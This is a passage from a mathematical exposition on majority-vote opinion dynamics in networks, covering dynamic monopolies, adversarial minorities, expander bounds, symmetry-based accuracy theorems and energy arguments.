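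Zehmakan later tightened the bound for thresholds above three quarters and showed that the new bound is close to the best possible. At a threshold of 80%, a monopoly in a network of a million people must have at least 1,599 members. A group of 2,000 is enough if they are all neighbours of one another and each has 499 followers of their own.

But this rule protects only black, the default colour. A member turns white only if more than three quarters of its neighbours are white, so black neighbours can turn it black even if they make up only a quarter of the total. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, two adjacent black members are enough to turn everyone black, even if the ring has a million members. The two keep each other black, and in every round the members next to the black stretch have a black neighbour on one side, so they turn black too.

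The rule therefore helps a group find the truth only if the default opinion is the true one, and a group that already knew which opinion was true would not need to vote. The theorems do not cover the even-handed rule, in which people keep their current opinion, whichever it is, unless more than three quarters of their neighbours disagree.

### Just above one half

Less is known about thresholds between one half and three quarters. Berger shows that very small monopolies are still possible when the threshold is above one half but below 257/513, or about 50.1%. The construction needs more than eighteen people, and the number grows slowly with the size of the network.

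Even this small change breaks the original design, in which a few links to the anchors could decide the opinion of someone with thousands of neighbours because the others' votes cancelled out. If white needs 50.05% of the neighbours, a few extra votes are not enough for someone with many thousands of neighbours. The number of permanently white neighbours has to grow with the number of copies.

Berger's solution is a chain of networks, each with twice as many sets of copies as the one before. The first network has only 32 sets, few enough for the anchors to turn it white. Its copied members of one particular kind then act as the anchors for the next network. There are 32 of these members in the first network, 64 in the second and 128 in the third, so their votes double each time the networks double in size.

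The first network in the chain needs thirty-six starters, because Berger uses the version with twins. Every later network needs only thirty, since it has no anchors of its own. To convert more than 2²⁰ people (just over a million), the chain needs sixteen networks and 36 + 15 × 30 = 486 starters. For more than a billion people, it needs 786 starters. A square-root bound like the one for three quarters would require more than 1,000 starters for a million people and more than 32,000 for a billion. Berger only outlines the proof that the chain works and leaves the round-by-round checking to the reader.

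It is still unknown whether a fixed number of people, like the eighteen, could convert a network of any size at a threshold above one half. Berger proves that if they could, the number of rounds needed would grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the network's size, whereas twenty rounds are always enough at a bare majority.

The reason is again the overlap between two successive rounds. At a threshold of two thirds, for example, a person who becomes settled must have more than a third of their neighbours among those already settled. So the newcomers in any round have, in total, fewer than three times as many links as the people who settled before them. The settled people's total links, counted person by person, can therefore grow at most fourfold per round. Eighteen people could not convert a connected network of a million in fewer than six rounds, and each further fourfold increase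 in size would add a round to this minimum.

Zehmakan lists as an open problem whether monopolies must grow with the square root of the network's size at thresholds above one half and up to three quarters. Berger's chain rules this out just above one half, where the monopoly needs only thirty more people each time the network doubles, but the question remains open from about 50.1% up to three quarters. The existing proof does not extend below three quarters because the overlap between two successive rounds may then contain less than half of a person's neighbours, so a newcomer could add more links to the count than they remove.

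## Which networks can be turned by a well-chosen minority?

The elders and Berger's eighteen mislead a group only if they all happen to start out wrong, but an adversary could arrange this. Suppose the adversary chooses a minority of members to start out wrong, and also chooses the order in which members revise. At each step the adversary picks one member who disagrees with most of their neighbours, and that member switches. The process stops when no such member is left.

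Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2014), in *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks*, asked which networks are safe, meaning that the adversary can never overturn the starting majority. They found that almost none are. With an odd number of members, the only safe networks are those with no links and complete networks, where every member is linked to every other. With an even number, a few nearly complete networks are safe too.

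### One missing link

Suppose 501 people in a complete network of 1,001 start out right. Each of them sees 500 right neighbours and 500 wrong ones, which is a tie, so none of them can switch. Each wrong person sees 501 right neighbours and 499 wrong ones, and switches when picked, so the right majority can only grow.

Now suppose we remove the link between Fay and Gus, who both start out right. Fay then has 499 right neighbours and 500 wrong ones. If the adversary picks her first, she switches, and 501 people are now wrong. None of them will switch, because each sees at least as many wrong neighbours as right ones. Everyone who is still right sees a wrong majority, so all 1,001 people end up wrong.

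The wrong answer wins only if Fay or Gus switches first. If one of the 500 wrong people switches before them, the right answer gains a vote, Fay no longer sees a wrong majority, and everyone ends up right. At the start 502 people are ready to switch, so with a random order the wrong answer would win only 2 times in 502. With synchronous updating, only Fay and Gus would be wrong after one round, and nobody would be wrong after two.

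### How the proof finds the minority

When a group has an odd number of members, Auletta, Caragiannis and their co-authors split it into two sides whose sizes differ by one, choosing the split with the fewest links between the sides. Everyone on the larger side then has at least as many neighbours on their own side as on the other. If someone had fewer, moving that person across would swap the two sizes and leave fewer links between the sides, which is impossible because the original split already had the fewest.

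Suppose someone on the larger side, whom we call the swing member, has more neighbours on that side than on the other. The adversary gives the right answer to the swing member and everyone on the smaller side, and the wrong answer to everyone else. The right answer then starts with a lead of one.

The swing member sees more wrong neighbours than right ones, so when the adversary picks them, they switch. The whole larger side is now wrong. Each of its members has at least as many wrong neighbours as right ones, so none of them will ever switch to the right answer. From then on, only members of the smaller side can switch, and any who do add to the wrong majority.

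In the five-person network, for example, the best split puts Ada, Ben and Cleo on one side and Dan and Eve on the other, with one link between the sides. Ada has two neighbours on her own side and none on the other, so she can be the swing member. This gives the starting position used earlier, in which Ben and Cleo are wrong. The wrong answer wins if Ada revises first.

In another case, everyone on the larger side has exactly as many neighbours on the other side as on their own. The proof then works by moving or exchanging members until a swing member appears, which is always possible unless the network is complete or has no links.

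For an even number of members, the proof is longer and a final tie counts as an overturned majority. In some networks, the adversary can force at most a tie. For example, if four people have only one link among them and one of the linked pair starts out wrong, the adversary can turn the other, and the group ends two against two. The safe networks of even size include those in which each member is linked to all the others or all but one. In the other safe networks, one member has very few neighbours (at most two in one kind of network and four in another), and the rest are completely or almost completely linked to one another.

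### How large the minority has to be

The minority in this proof is as large as possible, 500 people out of 1,001, but the adversary has to choose at most two switches. After that, any order leads to the same result.

This makes the theorem less alarming for a jury. At p = 0.6, the probability that exactly 501 of 1,001 people start out right is about 4 in 100 billion, and even then the people who start out wrong would have to be in particular positions in the network. Under the theorem, a majority of one also counts as overturned if a single vote changes. In a network of 1,001 people with only one link, the most the adversary can do is change a 501–500 majority into a 500–501 minority.

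A much smaller minority is enough in some networks, such as a star, where the hub can convert all the others if they revise before it does. Auletta, Caragiannis and their co-authors prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a minority below a given size can win in a network, for any limit between an eighth and a quarter of the group. This means that no fast test exists unless many other problems that seem hard also have fast solutions. Their proof translates logical formulas into networks, using 25 members for each variable and 18 for each clause. A small minority can win in such a network exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the whole formula true.

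The hard part for the adversary is choosing whom to mislead at the start. Once the starting opinions are fixed, it is easy to find an order of updates that leaves as many people wrong as possible. The adversary first switches members who are right but see a wrong majority among their neighbors, until none remain, and only then lets members who are wrong but see a right majority switch back.

The hardness result applies to methods that would work for every network. Particular kinds of network may still be easy to judge, and the result doesn't imply that any network is more or less vulnerable.

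### Stubborn members

*Information Retention in Heterogeneous Majority Dynamics* (Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2017) studies people who give some weight to their own first judgment, and so might seem harder to turn. It gives each member a level of stubbornness, *a*. A member leaves their starting opinion only if the neighbours against it outnumber those for it by more than *a*, and returns to it when the margin falls to *a* or below. The rule comes from a game that *Discrete Preference Games in Heterogeneous Social Networks* (2016) treats at greater length. In the game, people face one penalty for departing from their own belief and another for each neighbour they disagree with. Someone who cares ten times as much about their own belief as about agreeing with any one neighbour has a stubbornness of ten.

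A member with d neighbours in a group of n counts as stubborn if its stubbornness, a, is at least d or at least n − 1 − d. Such a member never gives up an opinion that the majority of the group holds. If a is at least d, even unanimous neighbours can't produce the margin needed to change the member's opinion. If a is at least n − 1 − d, the member sees so much of the group that a minority has too few people to produce that margin. In a group of 1,001 where everyone has a stubbornness of 100, the stubborn members are those with at most 100 neighbours or at least 900.

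If a group has an odd number of members and at least one isn't stubborn, the adversary can always find a start in which the right answer leads by one and a swing member's switch permanently overturns that lead. Suppose that in the group of 1,001 only Hana, who has 300 neighbours, isn't stubborn. The adversary picks 500 others to be wrong, including at least 201 of her neighbours. She switches, giving the wrong answer a permanent majority. A smaller minority could not win, because Hana is the only person who would ever leave the majority.

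If every member has zero stubbornness, the only members who count as stubborn are those with no neighbours and those who are everyone's neighbour, which gives the same two exceptions as before. Stubbornness therefore makes more networks safe, but only if every member is stubborn.

In this setting, it is NP-hard to decide whether a minority below a given size can win, for size limits from about 7% of the group to just under half.

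### Half the group can convert everyone

The adversary may want unanimity instead of a bare majority. In 2018, Auletta, Ferraioli and Greco proved in *Reasoning about Consensus when Opinions Diffuse through Majority Dynamics* that every connected network contains a group of half its members (rounded up) that can convert all the others if the adversary chooses the order of updates.

The proof again splits the group into two equal or nearly equal sides, but this time with many links between them. One side starts out wrong, so most members of the other side have more wrong neighbours than right ones, and each switch makes the next one easier. The wrong side doesn't need to protect itself, as the minority in the earlier proof did, because the adversary never picks its members. Much of the proof deals with members whose neighbours are split equally between the sides.

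On a ring of 1,000 people, the adversary can make every second person wrong. Each of the others then has two wrong neighbours and switches when picked, so everyone ends up wrong if these people are picked first. If the wrong people were picked first instead, everyone would end up right.

No smaller group can convert this ring. Two adjacent right people each face at worst a tie, so neither ever switches. The wrong group must therefore leave no two right people side by side, which takes at least 500 members. So the theorem can't guarantee a group smaller than half for every network.

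Earlier, Khoshkhah, Soltani and Zaker (2012) studied a process in which converts never go back. They showed in *On dynamic monopolies of graphs* that half the members are enough if at least one member has an odd number of neighbours. An adversary can imitate that process by never picking a convert again. The 2018 theorem also covers networks where every member has an even number of neighbours, such as rings. Auletta and Ferraioli (2020) showed in *On the complexity of reasoning about opinion diffusion under majority dynamics* that the opinion spreads in at most one step more than the number of members with an even number of neighbours. If every member has an odd number, it reaches everyone in a single step.

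For any fixed share below one half, the answer depends on the network and is NP-hard to decide. For example, take a network in which everyone has three friends, and give each person two followers who know nobody else. If two friends and their followers all start out right, each friend has three right neighbours out of five, so neither ever switches. The adversary must therefore start with at least one person from every such pair or their followers. Choosing a follower is never better than choosing the person they follow, so the adversary needs a set that includes at least one person from every friendship. Any such set is enough, since everyone outside it has three wrong friends. Finding the smallest such set is a well-known NP-hard problem. Auletta and Ferraioli found that questions of this kind become tractable on tree-like networks.

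### Networks in which small groups always fail

Berger's networks show how small a dynamic monopoly can be, but most networks are not like them. Gärtner and Zehmakan (2017), in *Majority Model on Random Regular Graphs*, studied networks drawn at random from all those in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, d. They proved that, under synchronous updating, if d is larger than some constant, the smallest dynamic monopoly almost certainly contains at least a fixed fraction of the members, so a fixed number like eighteen is not enough as the network grows.

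A small group can't supply a majority to many people at once. To control a person's next opinion, it needs at least half of that person's d links. When links are random, a group with a small share of the members rarely has half of anyone's links. Gärtner and Zehmakan show that a group of s people, if s is below a certain fraction of the network, almost certainly controls fewer than about 10s/d others in the next round. If d is well above ten, fewer people hold the group's opinion each round, and it soon dies out.

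This answered Peleg's question of whether regular networks with this resistance exist. The proof shows that almost all regular networks have it when d is large, but it doesn't give the fraction or the minimum d, or identify a particular network. *Opinion Forming in Erdos-Renyi Random Graph and Expanders* (2018) constructs explicit networks with a closely related property, that any group up to a fixed fraction of the members controls only a small multiple of 1/d times its own number in the next round.

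Random regular networks are expanders, which means that they have no poorly connected parts. The number of links between any two sets of members is close to what the sizes of the sets would suggest, and the second eigenvalue, a number computed from the table of who is linked to whom, limits the deviation. Let σ be this eigenvalue divided by the degree d, so that a small σ means strong expansion. Zehmakan (2019) proved in *Target Set in Threshold Models* that in a regular network with synchronous updating, any minority with a share below ½ − 2σ dies out, wherever the adversary puts it and even if it wins every tie. In large random regular networks, σ is almost certainly at most 2/√d, so a minority with a share below ½ − 4/√d is too small to survive.

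The same property of expanders also limits an adversary who chooses the order of updates, a case the theorem doesn't cover. Suppose a minority with share b grows to half the group. The adversary gains nothing by letting members leave the minority, so we can assume the minority only grows.

1. Each convert has more than d/2 neighbours who are already on the minority's side. Growing from b to one half therefore adds more than (½ − b)nd/2 links within that side.
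2. In an expander, a set with share s has about s²nd/2 links inside it. Growth from b to one half can therefore add only about (¼ − b²)nd/2.
3. Both can hold only if (½ − b)² is smaller than the error in the estimate, which is at most σ/2. So b must be greater than ½ − √(σ/2).

| Neighbours per member | Synchronous updating: a smaller minority dies out | Adversary's order: a smaller minority can't reach half |
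|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 40% |

The percentages are guarantees for large random regular networks. A minority above them may still lose.

### Why a random minority loses on the same network

Auletta, Caragiannis and their co-authors stress that their theorem applies to expanders, although other work shows that a random start on an expander almost always ends in agreement on the majority's opinion. The two results are compatible because the theorem requires only one bad start among the 2ⁿ possible starts of a network with n members.

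In a large random regular network where each member has 1,000 neighbours, every bad start has a minority of at least 32%, according to the table. At p = 0.7, the wrong members almost always make up very close to 30% of a large group, which is too few for a bad start even if an adversary could choose their positions and the order of revision.

At p = 0.6 with 100 neighbours each, about 40% of members start out wrong, and the table no longer rules out a win for a well-placed minority. But when the wrong opinions are placed at random, a member sees a wrong majority less than 2% of the time, so with synchronous updating only about 2% of the group is wrong after the first round. That is too few to win from any position. To win, an adversary would have to concentrate the wrong opinions around the same people, so that those people see a wrong majority and keep one another wrong.

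*Majority Opinion Diffusion in Social Networks* (Zehmakan, 2020) studies a related model in which only some members, the early adopters, start with an opinion. The others have none until a neighbour does, and then permanently take the most common opinion among their neighbours. One attacker chooses the early adopters and which of them are wrong, up to just under half. Regular networks with strong enough expansion defeat this attacker. If 10% of the members are early adopters and 60% of those are right, the guarantee covers large random regular networks with at least about 4,400 neighbours per member. Another attacker chooses the early adopters but leaves their errors to chance. A network almost certainly defeats this attacker if nobody has too many neighbours, even if the network isn't an expander.

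Real social networks are far from regular. In *Majority vote and monopolies in social networks*, Avin, Mizrachi and colleagues (2019) held local majority votes on several of them, with an elite of well-connected people on one side and everyone else on the other. The elite won despite its small size, and its position remained stable. The researchers assigned the two sides, so the experiment measures how much power an elite would have if its members agreed.

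## When is a group safe because no member has a special position?

The hub of a star, the three elders and Berger's eighteen can all mislead a group because almost nobody else shares their positions in the network. Mossel and colleagues proved that if each kind of position is shared by many people, the final vote is almost certainly correct, however long the copying goes on.

### Social types

A symmetry of a network is a way for its members to trade places so that everyone keeps the same neighbours. Two members have the same social type if some symmetry moves one into the other's place. In a drawing of the network without names, you couldn't tell which is which.

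On a ring, everyone can move round together by any number of places without disturbing the links, so all the members have the same type. The same is true of a complete network. A star has two types, because its outer members can trade places with each other but not with the hub, which is the only member with more than one neighbour. In the five-person network, Ada and Ben can trade places, while Cleo, Dan and Eve each have a type of their own.

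Let m be the size of the smallest type. A ring of 1,001 people has m = 1,001, while a star of any size has m = 1. The three elders form a type, so m is at most 3 in their network, no matter how many groups it contains.

The theorem covers any network with an odd number of members. Let δ = 2p − 1, the difference between a member's chances of starting out right and starting out wrong. (This is unrelated to the error probability δ(G, p) in Tamuz and Tessler's test.) Then

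the final vote is wrong with probability at most C · m^(−Cδ/log(1/δ)),

where C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the network, on p or on the number of rounds before the vote. For any fixed p, the error tends to zero as m grows. The formula needs a correction when p is close to one, because log(1/δ) then approaches zero and the bound becomes too small. The proof itself gives log(4/δ), which avoids the problem.

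Because the final vote is reliable, these networks also retain the information. Earlier work by Kalai implied a similar result, but only if every type had far more than n/log n members in a group of n. The new bound holds even if the smallest type is a tiny share of the group, as long as its size keeps growing as n does.

### How accuracy grows with p

The proof treats the copying and the vote as one procedure, which takes the starting opinions and returns a winner. This procedure is fair and monotone, as described earlier. It also respects the network's symmetries, meaning that the same answer wins if people trade starting opinions in a way that matches a symmetry.

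Let A(p) be the probability that the final vote is right. At p = ½ the starting opinions contain no information about the truth, and A equals ½ by fairness. The proof shows that A rises steeply as p increases above ½.

The slope depends on influence. A member is pivotal if changing their starting opinion, with everyone else's held fixed, would change the winner. The member's influence is the probability of being pivotal. Russo's formula, which dates from around 1980, states that the slope of A is the total influence of all the members:

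A′(p) = I₁(p) + I₂(p) + … + Iₙ(p).

To see why, suppose that only Ada's accuracy increases, by a tiny amount h. With probability h, she now starts out right where she would have started out wrong. This changes the vote only if she is pivotal, and monotonicity means that the change is from wrong to right. The accuracy of the vote therefore rises by h times her influence. If everyone's accuracy increases by h, these gains add up.

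We can check this in the five-person network, where the final vote always matches the majority of the starting opinions of Ada, Ben and Cleo. Ada is pivotal when Ben and Cleo disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p), and Ben and Cleo are each pivotal with the same probability. Dan and Eve have no influence. The probabilities add up to 6p(1 − p), which matches the slope of 3p² − 2p³, the accuracy of a three-person majority.

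In a direct vote of 1,001 people, each person has an influence of 2.5% at p = ½, so the total is about 25. If the same people are connected in a star and vote after one round, the hub has an influence of one and everyone else has none, so the total is one. Mossel shows that at p = ½, no fair and monotone procedure has a greater total influence than a direct majority vote, or a smaller one than a procedure that follows one person.

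### Why individuals don't become less accurate

Russo's formula also gives a short proof of the lemma mentioned earlier, that on any network each member's chance of being right never falls below p. The lemma doesn't require large social types and applies to any fair and monotone result of the starting opinions, including one member's opinion after ten rounds. Let A(p) now be the probability that this opinion is right.

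The other ingredient is the Efron–Stein inequality. It limits the variance of a result by adding up, for each person, the average variance that remains when we know everyone's starting opinion except theirs. An opinion that is right with probability A has variance A(1 − A). If we know all the starting opinions except Ben's, the result is still uncertain only when Ben is pivotal, and its variance is then p(1 − p). The inequality therefore becomes

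A(1 − A) ≤ p(1 − p) × total influence.

By Russo's formula, the total influence is A′, so

A′ / [A(1 − A)] ≥ 1 / [p(1 − p)].

The left side is the rate at which log(A/(1 − A)) grows as p increases, and the right side is the same rate for log(p/(1 − p)). Both logarithms are zero at p = ½, because fairness makes A one half there. The first grows at least as fast as the second, so A is at least p for every p above one half. Mossel and colleagues use the same two facts in a proof by contradiction.

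A member is equally likely to be right before and after the copying only if the result depends on a single person's starting opinion, as the opinions of a star's outer members do after one round. In every other case, the member is more likely to be right after the copying.

So when a large group loses the truth, its members' errors must be correlated. Suppose the final vote is wrong with probability e. The share of right opinions averages at least p but is below one half with probability e, so its variance is at least e(p − ½)². This variance equals the average covariance over all pairs of members. If e stays above some positive number as the network grows, the average covariance can't shrink to zero, as it would if opinions were independent.

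### Why small influences add up to a large total

The Efron–Stein inequality shows only that the vote is at least as accurate as one person, which is true even of a star. To prove that the vote becomes almost perfect, we need a much steeper slope. Talagrand's inequality provides it, in the form that Mossel and Tamuz give:

total influence ≥ K · log(1/ε) · A(1 − A),

where ε is the largest influence that any member has and K is a positive constant. If nobody has much influence, the total must be large. *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) points out that this can seem counterintuitive, because the total is just the sum of the individual influences.

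Mossel's lecture notes prove it with a thought experiment. We run the procedure once and record the winner, then redraw some of the starting opinions at random, run it again and compare the winners. The two winners are the same if we redraw nothing and independent if we redraw everything, so their covariance falls from A(1 − A) to zero as the share of redrawn opinions rises from none to all.

This fall is the sum of the members' contributions. At each stage, a member's contribution is proportional to the probability that they are pivotal both before and after the redrawing. That probability is at most their influence, and using this bound throughout gives the Efron–Stein inequality again.

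But a member who is rarely pivotal is unlikely to be pivotal both before and after we redraw some of the opinions, and the Bonami–Beckner inequality bounds the probability. Suppose p = ½ and a member is pivotal in one out of 1,000 starts. If we redraw each opinion with probability one half, the member is pivotal both times in at most one case out of 10,000. People with little influence therefore contribute much less to the fall than we would expect from their influence alone. Since the contributions must add up to A(1 − A), a group in which everyone has little influence must have a large total influence. The calculation gives the factor log(1/ε), where log is the natural logarithm, and K = 2 is small enough for p between 0.5 and 0.6.

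### How types share influence

Talagrand's inequality gives a steep slope unless somebody has high influence. This exception is not a problem when social types are large, because people of the same type have equal influence. If every type has at least m members and someone has influence ε, then at least m − 1 others have it too, so the total influence is at least mε.

This leaves two cases:

1. If the largest influence is at least (log m)/m, sharing alone makes the total at least log m.
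2. If the largest influence is smaller than that, Talagrand's inequality makes the total at least about K · log m · A(1 − A).

Since A is at least one half, the slope of A in both cases is at least c · log m · (1 − A) for some positive constant c. The probability of error, 1 − A, therefore shrinks at a proportional rate of at least c · log m as p increases. It is one half at p = ½, so at initial accuracy p it is at most ½ · m^(−c(p − ½)).

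This is slightly better than the published bound, which contains log(1/δ) because Mossel and colleagues allow more than two options, some of which may be very rare at the start. They therefore need a threshold theorem from Kalai and Mossel's *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) instead of Talagrand's inequality. For a group with a single type, Kalai and Mossel showed that the outcome is uncertain for only a fraction of order log log n/log n of the possible starting distributions. Lepsveridze and Lin's *Optimal Thresholds for Monotone Non-Boolean Functions* (2025) reduced this to 1/log n, the same order as for two options, and proved that no general bound can be better.

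The proof uses only the fairness, monotonicity and symmetry of majority dynamics, so it still works if people give some friends more weight than others, or change their minds only when all their friends disagree with them. It also works if the group replaces the final vote with a system like an electoral college. In these cases, types are groups of members who can trade starting opinions without affecting the result.

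Together, the theorem and the lemma on individual accuracy guarantee more than a bare majority. If m tends to infinity, the share of members who are right after copying almost certainly exceeds any fixed level below p. With p = 0.6, for example, at least 59% of a large enough group will almost certainly be right.

### The ring

The actual share can be much higher than this, and on a ring we can calculate it. Each person has two neighbours and keeps their opinion in a tie. Two adjacent people who agree never change their minds, because each always has at least one neighbour who agrees with them.

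The only people who switch are those whose neighbours both disagree with them, and they occur in stretches where right and wrong alternate. Such a stretch disappears from its ends inwards, as in this example with eight adjacent people (R for right, W for wrong):

| Round | Opinions |
|---|---|
| 0 | R R W R W R W W |
| 1 | R R R W R W W W |
| 2 | R R R R W W W W |

Each person ends up with the opinion of the nearest pair of adjacent people who agreed at the start. To find the probability that this opinion is right, we can start from one person and look outwards in both directions at once, one step at a time.

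Suppose we have not yet found an agreeing pair, and the last two people we reached, one on each side, are both right. If at least one of the next two people is also right, we have found a right pair, and the person in the middle will end up right. If both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)², the search continues with two wrong people at its ends. If at least one of the next two is then wrong, the person in the middle will end up wrong, so the search continues only if both are right, which has probability p².

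Let a be the probability of ending up right when the search has reached two right people, and b the same probability when it has reached two wrong ones. Then

a = 1 − (1 − p)² + (1 − p)²b and b = p²a.

The person in the middle starts out right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p, so they end up right with probability pa + (1 − p)b. When we solve the equations, this simplifies to

(2p² − p³) / (1 − p + p²).

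Mossel and colleagues obtain the same formula by dividing the ring into blocks. The formula is exact for an infinite line, and its error for a large ring is negligible.

| Initial accuracy (p) | Accuracy after one round | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57.5% | 58.3% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 66.3% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 80.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 97.9% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first round, when each person adopts the majority of three independent opinions. Later rounds add little, because only the stretches of alternating opinions are still changing.

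Errors on a ring are correlated only over short distances. At p = 0.6, a person's final opinion depends on someone more than ten places away in fewer than one in a million sets of starting opinions, because right and wrong opinions would have to alternate for ten places on both sides. People on opposite sides of a large ring are therefore practically independent, so local errors average out. The final vote is very reliable even though about a third of the group is still wrong.

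That third never learns the truth. In a ring of 1,001 people at p = 0.6, we can expect about 160 pairs of neighbours who both start out wrong, and none of these people will ever change their minds. So the theorem covers the group's vote but doesn't imply that its members will agree. Mossel and colleagues mention that a small group of people with many links to each other and few to anyone else can also prevent agreement, by holding a minority opinion forever.

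### A very slow guarantee

The error bound shrinks too slowly as the network grows to be of practical use. The argument above shows that, at p = ½, the slope of A is at least 2.9 in a network of about 1,000 people who are all of one type, and at least 6 in such a network of a million. For a direct vote, the slopes are about 25 and 800.

At p = 0.6, the same argument guarantees that the final vote of a million people is right a little over 90% of the time. It would take billions of people to guarantee 99% this way, whereas Hoeffding's inequality guarantees 99% for a direct vote of 231 people.

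On a ring, the true error is far smaller than the bound, so copying may be less harmful than the bound suggests. But no proof that relies only on monotonicity and symmetry can do much better, because Ben-Or and Linial's "tribes" voting rule has both properties and a total influence of only order log n. The rule divides the voters into many small tribes, whose size grows like log n, and the group votes yes if at least one tribe is unanimously in favour. All the voters have the same type, but the range of p over which the result is uncertain shrinks only like 1/log n, compared with 1/√n for a majority vote.

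Tribes isn't a fair rule, because it treats war and peace differently, and it doesn't arise from majority dynamics. A proof that used more of the specific properties of majority dynamics might therefore give a much better bound.

### Small types that do no harm

The theorem also requires exact symmetry, which real networks rarely have and which even small changes can destroy. If we add one person to a ring of 1,000 and link them to just one member, the newcomer and that member each become the only person of their type. The smallest type then has one member, which makes the bound useless, although the newcomer hardly affects the vote. A large random network in which each pair is linked with probability one half almost certainly has no symmetries, so everyone in it is the only person of their type.

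Mossel and colleagues describe the condition on types as necessary, meaning that the theorem would be false without it, as the elders' network proves. But a network with a small type can still find the truth. A large star that votes after two rounds, for example, almost always does. The hub has a type of its own, but its starting opinion matters only if the outer members' starting opinions are tied, which becomes less likely as the star grows.

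Influence gives a more precise condition. Kalai and Lifshitz (2025), in *On Shapley Values and Threshold Intervals*, measure it by the Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory. A member's Shapley value is their influence averaged over all values of p from zero to one. An earlier theorem by Kalai implies that, for fair and monotone procedures, the vote finds the truth in large groups at every p above one half exactly when the largest Shapley value tends to zero.

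Kalai and Lifshitz also show that if no member's Shapley value exceeds t, the range of p over which the result is uncertain is at most a constant times 1/log(1/t) long. With two opinions, this gives a short proof of the theorem on social types. The Shapley values of all the members add up to one, and members of the same type have equal values, so no member's value can exceed 1/m.

Kalai and Lifshitz also give an example in which a voter with a special position has great influence at p = ½ but does no harm. A group of n people takes a majority vote, but if the lead is smaller than n^(2/3), one of the voters, the judge, decides alone. With a million voters, the judge decides whenever the lead is below 10,000. At p = ½ the lead is almost always smaller than that, so the judge's influence is close to one. At p = 0.6 the right answer leads by about 200,000 votes, and the judge almost never decides.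 The judge's Shapley value is only about 1% and tends to zero as the group grows.

Kalai's condition therefore separates harmless special positions from harmful ones, which the size of a type can't do. But it is hard to apply to a given network, because it requires working out how much influence each starting opinion has after many rounds of copying.

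## Is a group safe if nobody has many neighbours?

The hub of a star, the three elders and most of Berger's eighteen gain neighbours as their networks grow. If nobody can have more than a hundred neighbours, none of these networks can become large. Such a cap provably stops a small group from converting everyone, but it is an open problem whether it also protects the truth. Tamuz and Tessler conjecture that it does and have proved it for some kinds of network.

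### Energy

The main tool is the count of disagreements that Goles and Olivos used to show that opinions end in a cycle of length one or two. Suppose that all members revise at the same moment and that every degree is odd, so that there are no ties. For each member, count the neighbours whose current opinion differs from the member's next opinion. The energy E(t) is the sum of these counts:

E(t) = the number of ordered neighbour pairs (i, j) with xᵢ(t+1) ≠ xⱼ(t).

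Since each member's next opinion is the majority opinion among their neighbours, each count is simply the number of neighbours in the minority.

The energy never rises. To see this, we can compare E(t) with E(t−1), the energy one round earlier.

1. E(t−1) counts the pairs in which i's opinion in round t differs from j's opinion in round t−1. Links run both ways, so every pair appears in both orders and we can swap the names. E(t−1) is therefore also the number of pairs in which j's opinion in round t differs from i's opinion in round t−1.
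2. Both energies now use the opinions that i's neighbours hold in round t. E(t) compares them with i's opinion one round later, and E(t−1) compares them with i's opinion one round earlier.
3. If i holds the same opinion in rounds t−1 and t+1, i's count is the same in both. If not, the later opinion is the one most neighbours hold in round t, so the earlier opinion is the one fewer of them hold. The count falls from the size of the majority to the size of the minority, which is a fall of at least one.

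So the energy falls by at least one for every member whose opinion differs from the one they held two rounds earlier. If there is no such member, it stays the same.

The argument still works when members with an even number of neighbours count themselves as an extra neighbour, as before. In the five-person network, the energy is 4 at the start, 3 after one round and 2 after every later round. Ada causes the first fall, because she starts out right but is wrong after round 2. Cleo causes the second, because she is right after round 1 but wrong after round 3.

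The energy is a whole number and can't be negative, so it must eventually stop falling. In the first round when it doesn't fall, every member has the same opinion as two rounds earlier. Each state determines the next, so the group then repeats the same one or two states forever. The energy starts below the number of links, because fewer than half of anyone's neighbours can be in the minority. This gives Mossel and Tamuz's limit on the number of rounds.

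The proof needs two-way links for the swap in step 1. In the ring of three people who each copy only the person on their left, the energy is zero in every round, but a lone dissenting opinion keeps moving around the ring forever.

### A limit on monopolies

Energy also limits how small a dynamic monopoly can be. Suppose k members start white and the other n − k start black. Each member's count at the start is at most the number of their white neighbours. Adding up these numbers over all members counts each white member once for every neighbour they have, so the starting energy is at most the sum of the white members' degrees.

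If the starters convert everyone, each of the other n − k members is black in round 0 and white in all late even rounds. At some point each of them must be white after having been black two rounds earlier, which lowers the energy by at least one. So n − k can't exceed the sum of the starters' degrees. If nobody has more than d neighbours, that sum is at most kd, and therefore

k ≥ n/(d + 1).

In a network of a million people with at most 99 neighbours each, a monopoly needs at least 10,000 members. Unlike the square-root bound for steady conquests, this limit also applies when members switch back and forth. It follows in a few steps from two claims about energy that Tamuz and Tessler prove.

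The deduction shows why Berger's starters must be hubs. In one of Berger's networks with a billion members, the degrees of the eighteen must add up to almost a billion, even allowing for ties. The three anchors have at most four neighbours each, so the other fifteen average more than 66 million. The only other member whose degree grows with the network is q, the one person outside the eighteen whom Berger doesn't copy.

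In some networks, the smallest monopoly is larger than the limit. On a square grid whose opposite edges join up, everyone has four neighbours and counts their own opinion when those neighbours are tied, so the limit is a sixth of the members. *Dynamic Monopolies in Reversible Bootstrap Percolation* (2018) reports that the smallest monopoly on such a grid contains about a third of the members, or about half if it has to spread steadily. For grids of this kind in any number of dimensions, the smallest monopoly is about twice the limit.

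The same count works on an infinite network if each person has a finite number of neighbours. A finite set of starters then has finite energy, and each convert uses up at least one unit of it. Eighteen starters with three neighbours each can convert at most 54 others, even on an infinite network. Tamuz and Tessler conclude that no such network has a finite monopoly.

They write that they had not found this result in the literature, but Berger's paper contains a closely related one. It shows that if the starting set is finite, only finitely many people are white in any two successive rounds, even if some people have infinitely many neighbours. This rules out converting an infinite network in a finite number of rounds. The energy argument also rules out a conversion that reaches each person eventually but never finishes.

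### Why random errors are harder to control

Tamuz and Tessler conjecture that every sequence of ever larger finite networks in which nobody has more than d neighbours retains information at every p between one half and one.

The limit on monopolies doesn't prove this, because it concerns a few white members in a black network. In the jury setting, errors are spread across the whole network. At p = 0.6, about 40% of members start out wrong, but when everyone has three neighbours, the limit only rules out monopolies smaller than a quarter of the group.

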